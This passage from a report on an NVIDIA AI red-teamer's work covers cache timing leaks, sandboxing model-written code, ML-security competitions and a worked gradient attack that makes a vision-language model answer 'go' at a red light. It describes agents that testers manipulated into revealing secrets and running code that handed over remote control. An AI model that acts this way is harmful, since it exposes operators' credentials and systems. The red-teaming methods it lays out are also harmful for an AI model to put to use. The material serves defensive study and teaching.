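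The drawback is that the model has to process everything after the identifier again for each session. This matters little when users share little beyond the instructions, but more when hundreds of people ask about the same long report. If every prompt includes the report, a developer could move it ahead of the identifier, since its presence would reveal nothing about a particular user.

Lucas acknowledges that the timing signal is hard to read. Network delays vary, servers hold requests to process them in batches, and calls to outside tools take unpredictable amounts of time. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects in *CacheSolidarity*. As the number of requests per second rose, the difference between cached and uncached response times shrank until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Larger models and longer shared passages made the difference easier to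 see, while a faster processor made it harder to see.

The Orlando question would be a difficult target in practice. Timing differences are hard to detect in prompts of under 100 tokens, and OpenAI caches only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens. The serving program vLLM stores results in blocks, which held 16 tokens each in this study, so an attacker has to guess a whole block correctly to see a speedup. The risk is greater on a lightly loaded service where many users fill in the same long template and the private details come near the end.

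OpenAI separates its customers' caches by organisation, and Anthropic by workspace. This doesn't protect a travel application's users from one another if all their requests go through the developer's single account. vLLM shares its cache among all users by default, though it added an option to separate them after the leak received a CVE.

Pennas and colleagues' own defence restricts sharing only where it looks suspicious. It labels each cached block with the user who created it. When a second user's prompt matches part of the first user's, the system flags the point where the match ends, and from then on other users can't reuse the first user's blocks beyond that point. If each word in the Orlando example is a block, the attacker's opening request for Atlanta would match the first user's prompt only as far as "for". The system would flag that point, so guessing Orlando or August would not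 speed up her later requests.

In tests, this defence gave up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating every user, and it added only 0.007 milliseconds to each request. The isolated version put the user's identifier at the start of the prompt, so users couldn't share even the instructions. Lucas's order should therefore lose less cache reuse and speed than the isolated version did. The defence protected 96.12% of prompts. It fails when the secret is in the first block or the attacker's first guess is right. The researchers recommend full isolation for anyone who needs absolute security.

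### Running code that the model wrote

Many applications ask a model to write a short program, for example to draw a chart, and then run it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly*, a post by Lucas from December 2024, starts with the simplest version:

1. The user asks for a chart.
2. The application adds its instructions and sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns Python code.
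4. The server passes the code to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.
5. The user receives the chart.

If a prompt injection makes the model write malicious code, step 4 gives the attacker control of the server and possibly access to other users' data. Lucas changes that step so that the user's browser runs the code instead of the server. The server places the code in a web page along with Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, and sends the page to the user. WebAssembly is a binary instruction format for running programs written in many languages inside a browser's sandbox, the restricted environment that stops web pages from reading a visitor's files or turning on her webcam. The browser loads Pyodide, installs the charting library, runs the code and draws the chart. Malicious code may fail because a library it needs is missing, and if it does run, it runs in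 the browser of the user who requested the chart. Conference Intel's *Sandboxing Agentic Workflows with WASM* records that Lucas also presented the design at the ShmooCon security conference in 2025.

Developers often try filtering the code instead. A filter might block `os`, a Python module that can run system commands, but miss `subprocess`, which can do the same, or an indirect route through another library. The red team used such a route against PandasAI, the tool whose CVE Lynch and Harang described. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, PandasAI checked generated code for dangerous operations, but the team bypassed the check by calling functions in libraries that the approved libraries had imported. The maintainers released a first fix in July 2024, and in November the team showed them that it could still be bypassed. The maintainers later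 offered an extension that runs the code in a container.

Containers separate programs but share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. A micro virtual machine such as Firecracker has its own kernel, which prevents that kind of escape. In 2024, Lucas objected that micro virtual machines take a lot of computing and engineering work. By January 2026, NVIDIA recommended virtual machines for coding agents and said the overhead was often modest compared with that of the model calls. The argument for running code in the browser to avoid that overhead is therefore weaker than it was, but the browser still keeps the code off the company's own machines.

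The browser sandbox protects the user's computer, but not necessarily the web page that runs the code. By default, Python code in Pyodide can import the page's global JavaScript scope, according to Pyodide's *Python API*. Malicious code could therefore read what is on the page or send requests to the application as the logged-in user. jupyter-kit's *Security model*, written for a tool that displays notebooks in web pages, tells developers to consider which cookies and parts of the site such code can reach. Lucas's post doesn't discuss this risk. The browser's rules on contacting other sites mainly stop a page from reading another site's reply, so malicious code could still send stolen data to another site.

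A developer can reduce the risk by running the code in a frame isolated from the user's login and limiting which sites the code can contact. Setting this up correctly takes care. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that researchers at Parameter Labs had taken over users' accounts through ChatGPT's HTML previews, even though OpenAI displays those previews in a sandboxed frame.

Some jobs can't move to the browser. According to its *FAQ*, Pyodide doesn't support threads, multiprocessing, raw network connections or starting other programs, which excludes much of what a coding agent does. Tasks that must continue after the user closes the tab, or that need a database password the user shouldn't see, also have to run elsewhere. Lucas's design suits charts and small calculations, but an application may not need generated code for these at all. In October 2025 the team advised having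 the application choose from a fixed set of permitted functions based on the model's reply, and using a sandbox only if running new code is unavoidable. For a bar chart, the model could supply the chart type and column names, and the developer's own code could draw it.

Tokarev and Pearl reported at DEF CON 34 in August 2026 that code could escape from Pyodide in all seven products they tested (*Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*). Their findings led to four CVEs with severity scores from 8.3 to 9.9. None of the affected set-ups was an ordinary browser page. The workflow tool n8n, the spreadsheet Grist and Cohere's Terrarium ran Pyodide on servers. Two others were toolkits for agents, and a sixth, cibuildwheel, tests Python packages on build machines. The seventh, stlite, can run in a browser, but the researchers were concerned about its optional desktop mode, which has access to the user's files.

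Escaped code gained whatever access the surrounding program had. In Lucas's design, that program is a web page. The Python code can already reach the page's JavaScript by default, and the browser's sandbox still surrounds both, so the finding doesn't break his design. But a developer who moves Pyodide back to a server, perhaps to use server data, loses the browser's protection.

### What the team keeps finding

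In October 2025, after assessing dozens of applications, the team listed its three most significant findings in an NVIDIA post that Lucas co-wrote. One was running model-written code without enough isolation.

Another problem was poor access control on the data stores used for retrieval. Users could read documents they had no right to see, sometimes because the permissions were wrong in the original system, and sometimes because the application had copied the documents using an account with too much read access. Restricting who can write to the store is harder. For example, if an application summarises a user's email, anyone who emails that user can add text to the store. The team suggests letting users exclude external mail or search it separately.

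The last was leaks through links and images, as in the forum example. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described these in mid-2023, and the team was still finding them two years later. The team recommends showing users the full address of a link before they follow it and restricting where images can come from.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of assessments up to July 2026. In the most common failure, agents holding individual users' credentials would answer anyone authorised to use the internal network. The team also repeatedly found tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and plain-text passwords or access keys that the agent could read.

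Developers most often tried to prevent misuse by instructing the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, and sometimes added a second model as a judge. The team regularly got past these defences by claiming to be debugging or to be administrators. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its environment. Where the network blocked outgoing connections, the testers sometimes obtained secrets through the chat. They gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks designed to fail, then led it to conclude that the secrets were causing the errors, and it displayed them.

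Controls outside the model worked better. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test, and blocking outgoing connections slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable. Neither post gives the number of systems with each flaw, so readers can't tell whether any of the flaws is becoming rarer. Both lists include running code under a model's control, which NVIDIA calls the highest-impact risk in any agent an attacker can reach.

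## Teaching people to attack machine-learning models

Lucas was writing puzzles about attacking models before most of these language-model applications existed. He had enjoyed a workshop on the subject but then found few ways to keep practising. People in conventional security practise with capture the flag (CTF) contests, in which players solve progressively harder puzzles to obtain hidden strings called flags. Lucas thought the format would suit attacks on models too.

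He sorted the puzzles in his collection, *HackThisAI*, by type of attack, using much the same categories as the red team. He explained that fooling a model matters because programs often choose what to do based on its answer. Anyone who controls the answer therefore has some control over the program. Each puzzle was a notebook, and several ran entirely in the browser through WebAssembly, which he later proposed for containing model-written code. Beginners could start with these without installing anything, though Lucas warned that the pages might be slow or buggy.

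Lucas no longer maintains the collection. He says its format later shaped two competitions at DEF CON, and he refers readers to the company Dreadnode. Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* describes the company's practice site, which has puzzles for beginners and experts.

### The DEF CON competitions

The first competition accompanied DEF CON 30 in August 2022. AI Village hosted it, and Lucas helped design and run it, according to his NVIDIA profile. The challenges came from AI Village members at NVIDIA, AWS Security, Orang Labs and NetSec Explained. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reports that over 3,000 people from more than 70 countries took part. They had a month to work through 22 challenges on Kaggle, which gave $25,000 in prizes.

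In the Inference challenge, players could send pictures to an image classifier and see its outputs, but could not inspect the model itself. They had to recover training images that showed the characters of the flag, "D3FC0N". Some generated images by changing pixel values at random. Others guessed that the organisers had used a standard dataset and sent in pictures from EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters and digits. Others used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which includes an attack that adjusts an image until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence.

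NVIDIA calls this membership inference, which fits the players who tested EMNIST images, but those who built the pictures from scratch were performing inversion. A defender can learn from either attack that keeping the weights private does not protect the training data. Hiding the classifier's confidence scores and limiting the number of queries would make inversion harder, but would probably do less against someone who has already guessed where the data came from.

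The red team later studied public Kaggle code and found nobody importing the toolbox, so these players' use of it is a little puzzling. Perhaps they worked on their own machines or kept their notebooks private.

Crop2 was about poisoning, and nobody solved it during the competition. Players received a poisoned model for cropping images and one example of its training data, and had to recreate the poisoned image to within a set margin of error. NVIDIA put the number of possibilities at over 800 billion. The day after the competition ended, the organisers released hints, including one that the colours probably came from the default palettes of matplotlib, a common Python charting library. This left hundreds of thousands of possibilities, and a player found the answer within hours. He had needed only nine colours, but told the organisers he had been working with 16 million.

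NVIDIA doesn't show how it counted, but the figures fit a search over one pixel position and one colour at a time. Dividing 800 billion by the 16.8 million colours a screen can show gives about 48,000 positions. With only nine colours, the same positions give about 430,000 combinations. The number of complete images would be far larger.

A defender who suspects that someone has poisoned a model faces much the same problem as these players. The defender can't try every possible trigger, but knowing which tools the attacker used may make the search manageable. This difficulty is also a good reason to keep records of training data, since finding a bad example in a dataset is much easier than reconstructing it from the finished model.

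The second competition, for DEF CON 31 in 2023, had 27 challenges. Repossi (2023), in *Kaggle DEFCON31*, reports finishing 75th out of 1,345 people. Another player's account, *defcon31 kaggle ctf challenge* (2023), describes puzzles involving text, images and sound, including six prompt-injection puzzles called "What is the Flag" and one about running code through a pickle file.

Lucas influenced the 2023 event through HackThisAI, but it is unclear whether he helped run it. His NVIDIA profile mentions only the 2022 competition. The schedule in AI Village's *DEFCON 31* lists Will Pearce, Lucas's co-author on the red team's framework, as the speaker for the opening talk on the competition. Neither year's schedule lists a talk under Lucas's name, although he may have spoken at the 2022 results session, which AI Village (2022) lists under "CTF Authors".

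### The Black Hat course

The red team also taught a two-day course at the Black Hat USA conference in 2023, using more than 20 notebooks and 200 slides. Students began with the basics of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and went on to all five model attacks, the team's assessment framework and attacks on language models. NVIDIA concedes that "it was a lot", and students took the material home to finish at their own pace.

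Many of the students asked how likely such attacks were and how much damage they could do. Most of their industries were only beginning to adopt or secure machine learning, so the team wanted them to understand the threats well enough to choose suitable controls. NVIDIA's account doesn't name the instructors, so this report credits the team.

The team planned to repeat the course at Black Hat Europe that December. In August 2024 it taught a version in Las Vegas with Dreadnode, for students ranging from data scientists to heads of security. In the labs, students made images that fooled a classifier, poisoned training data and tried prompt injection. By then people could also take the course online at their own pace, as *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, according to NVIDIA (2024). Anyone who had attended a workshop could use it to keep practicing, as Lucas had wanted.

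### Making a red light mean "go"

Lucas refers readers to that course in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a January 2026 post that works through an evasion attack. His target is PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google that takes an image and text and replies in text. Its vision component, SigLIP, converts the image into tokens. The model joins these to the question's tokens and passes them all to a language model, Gemma 2, which writes the answer.

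Lucas gives the model a picture of a red traffic light and asks, "should I stop or go?" The model outputs "stop". In his example, the attacker can change the image but not the question, and so cannot use an ordinary text injection.

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in this set-up always chooses the token with the highest score. Lucas turns the attacker's aim into a single number, the loss:

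$$L(x) = -\left(z_{\text{go}}(x) - z_{\text{stop}}(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $z_{\text{go}}$ and $z_{\text{stop}}$ are the scores for "go" and "stop". The loss is positive when "stop" scores higher and negative when "go" does, so the attacker wants to make it as low as possible.

To do this, Lucas uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps. In its usual form, each step is:

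$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_t - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)\right)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount, $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection, $\Pi_{\epsilon}$, then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, which keeps the change hard to see. For example, if a pixel value starts at 200, with $\alpha$ set to 2 and $\epsilon$ to 8, it can move by 2 at each step but must stay between 192 and 208.

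Lucas ran 20 steps and recorded the scores after every fourth:

| Step | "stop" | "go" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 1.3125 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | −4.1875 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | −6.5938 |
| 16 | 5.938 | 13.750 | −7.8125 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | −8.1250 |

By step 8 the answer had changed to "go". After that, the score for "go" barely rose, and most of the gain came from lowering the score for "stop". The final gap makes "go" about 3,400 times as likely as "stop".

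A conventional traffic-light classifier might have only two possible outputs, "stop" and "go", so an attacker could only make it choose the wrong one. PaliGemma 2 can output any token in its vocabulary, and when Lucas targeted "eject" instead of "go", the model produced "eject". A developer may never have considered how the rest of the system would handle such an output. Rejecting everything except "stop" and "go" would block "eject" but not a false "go". Protecting against a false "go" requires a second source of information or a safety control that does not depend on the model.

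Lucas also tried changing only a white square within the picture, to imitate a sticker. He thought these patches would probably fail in the real world, because they would have to be placed exactly to the pixel. An attacker can make them more reliable by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the image during the attack. Patches may be more practical against agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, because an attacker could put one in a banner advertisement, and it wouldn't need to be subtle if no person was watching the screen.

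### Attacks without access to the model

Lucas's demonstration assumes that the attacker has the complete model and the exact prompt when preparing the image. That is realistic for an application built on an open model, but not on a closed commercial one. Security people have long complained about such assumptions. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, people at the village often remarked that an academic paper's threat model did not apply to the real world.

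An attacker without the model can prepare the image on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target. One player did something like this in the 2022 competition, when he deduced that a puzzle's classifier was based on the public model MobileNet and attacked it offline.

In 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that this works on major commercial systems. They ran ordinary PGD against several public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a shared form, and the altered images then fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Newer models have since replaced these, but the attack used techniques over a decade old.

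In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) looked for images that would make a model break its own rules, but could not find ones that worked reliably from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to make the model misidentify what an image shows and answer on that basis. They argue that this kind of attack transfers better because different models represent basic visual features in similar ways.

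This suggests that an attacker without the model should try to make the red light look green to it. Getting the answer "eject" would probably be harder, since that isn't the correct answer for any ordinary picture of a traffic light. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also supplies the image file directly, so their results apply more to uploaded pictures than to stickers seen through a car's camera. When the researchers didn't control the question, they could not use a false picture to make Grok announce a famous person's death, because Grok found nothing to corroborate the story.

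### Do competitions produce better defenders?

NVIDIA reasonably took the turnout in 2022 as a sign of "significant appetite" for learning about machine-learning security. Turnout and solved puzzles can't show that anyone went on to build a safer system, though. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that 504 people registered for a later event and 217 played. Among active teams, 98.2% finished the introductory task and 34.1% finished the last one. Completion would fall like this as the puzzles got harder, whether or not the players were learning.

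Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, come closer to testing the educational value. They wrote two puzzles about poisoning training data and surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon University. The puzzles interested the students in the threats, which is useful to a teacher but doesn't show that the students gained skill.

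The researchers also surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning had no statistically significant link to concern. This supports teaching security to machine-learning engineers, though the sample was very small and the result for machine-learning experience only just missed significance.

Competitions can provide more direct evidence when they test defences. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes an event in which teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its prompt, then attacked one another's defences. Attackers got past every defence at least once. A developer who didn't take part could still use that result when deciding whether to keep a password in a prompt. Showing that the training itself works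 would require comparing systems later built by people who had taken it with systems built by similar people who had not.

### When AI solves the puzzles

Competitions are also designed on the assumption that people do the solving. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of Crucible's language-model challenges. Some of these challenges have the same names as the 2023 "What is the Flag" puzzles. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they automated at least part of their attack, and 47.6% when they worked by hand.

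In one challenge, a chatbot had to keep a database table called "concessions" secret. An automated attack failed 613 times before it got the contents with a request that misspelled the name as "confessions". A person would probably have given up much earlier. In another challenge, someone working by hand got the flag on the twelfth try by phrasing the request as a riddle.

The gap between the success rates doesn't measure how much automation helps. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely write a script for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so automated attempts were more common on hard challenges. That should make automation look less effective than it is, but people who can write such scripts may be better attackers anyway, which would make it look more effective. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated, partly by using language models to classify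 them.

Someone still had to write these scripts. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Crucible challenges to AI models working alone, with the same starting notebook that people receive. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of them at least once in ten tries. On model inversion, the best models succeeded in fewer than 26% of their attempts. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are only a starting point.

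By 2026, AI was disrupting conventional security competitions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a university event for beginners whose organisers told the researchers they didn't need an AI policy because language models weren't much help. The researchers then built an agent that downloaded every challenge and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes.

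In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) writes that beginners used to learn by trying a puzzle, failing, reading someone else's solution and eventually writing solutions for others. Now an AI can solve the puzzle and write the explanation at once. A beginner who insists on learning by hand may spend a long time near the bottom of the leaderboard, below people who have learned less. Debono helps run competitions, and his company, OtterSec, has offered $100,000 to organisers with ideas for fixing the contests.

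One idea is to score players on how well they use a weakness instead of whether they find it. Debono wrote a shooting game in which teams had to work out how the software communicated, then build cheats and bots to beat one another. Players could use AI, but their own decisions still affected the result. He says he doesn't know how to extend this to other kinds of puzzle, such as cryptography or attacks on websites.

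Some organisers ask teams to explain their answers. *ritsec 2026*, written by an organiser, reports that it was fairly easy to tell when a team had put no thought into a challenge. Made-up flags were an even clearer sign, because models often guessed a plausible flag when they couldn't solve a puzzle. Other organisers try to design puzzles that AI can't solve. At the Insomni'hack competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved about eight gigabytes of data handed out in person, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers face to face. A course on attacking models probably couldn't rely on puzzles like these.

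Macaulay and colleagues think organisers should first decide what their competition is for. AI is a reasonable tool if the aim is to find the fastest route to a flag, but it defeats the purpose of a competition meant to develop or certify human skill. They suggest separate divisions, among other safeguards. They interviewed only three people, but the distinction helps to explain why players who disagree about AI so often fail to address each other's arguments.

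AI Village has embraced automation with *HalCTF*, the competition it announced for DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Players had to build agents to attack the targets and could not attack them directly. All the agents used a shared model service so that nobody could win by buying more computing power. This format teaches people to build automated attackers, which a modern red team needs. It may teach them less about why an attack works, which a defender has to understand to fix the flaw.

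HackThisAI and the online course are less vulnerable to this problem. Neither depends on a leaderboard, so students gain nothing by having an AI do the exercises. They can also use an AI as a tutor when they get stuck, and Macaulay and colleagues report that AI has helped newcomers get started on puzzles that would once have been too hard for them.
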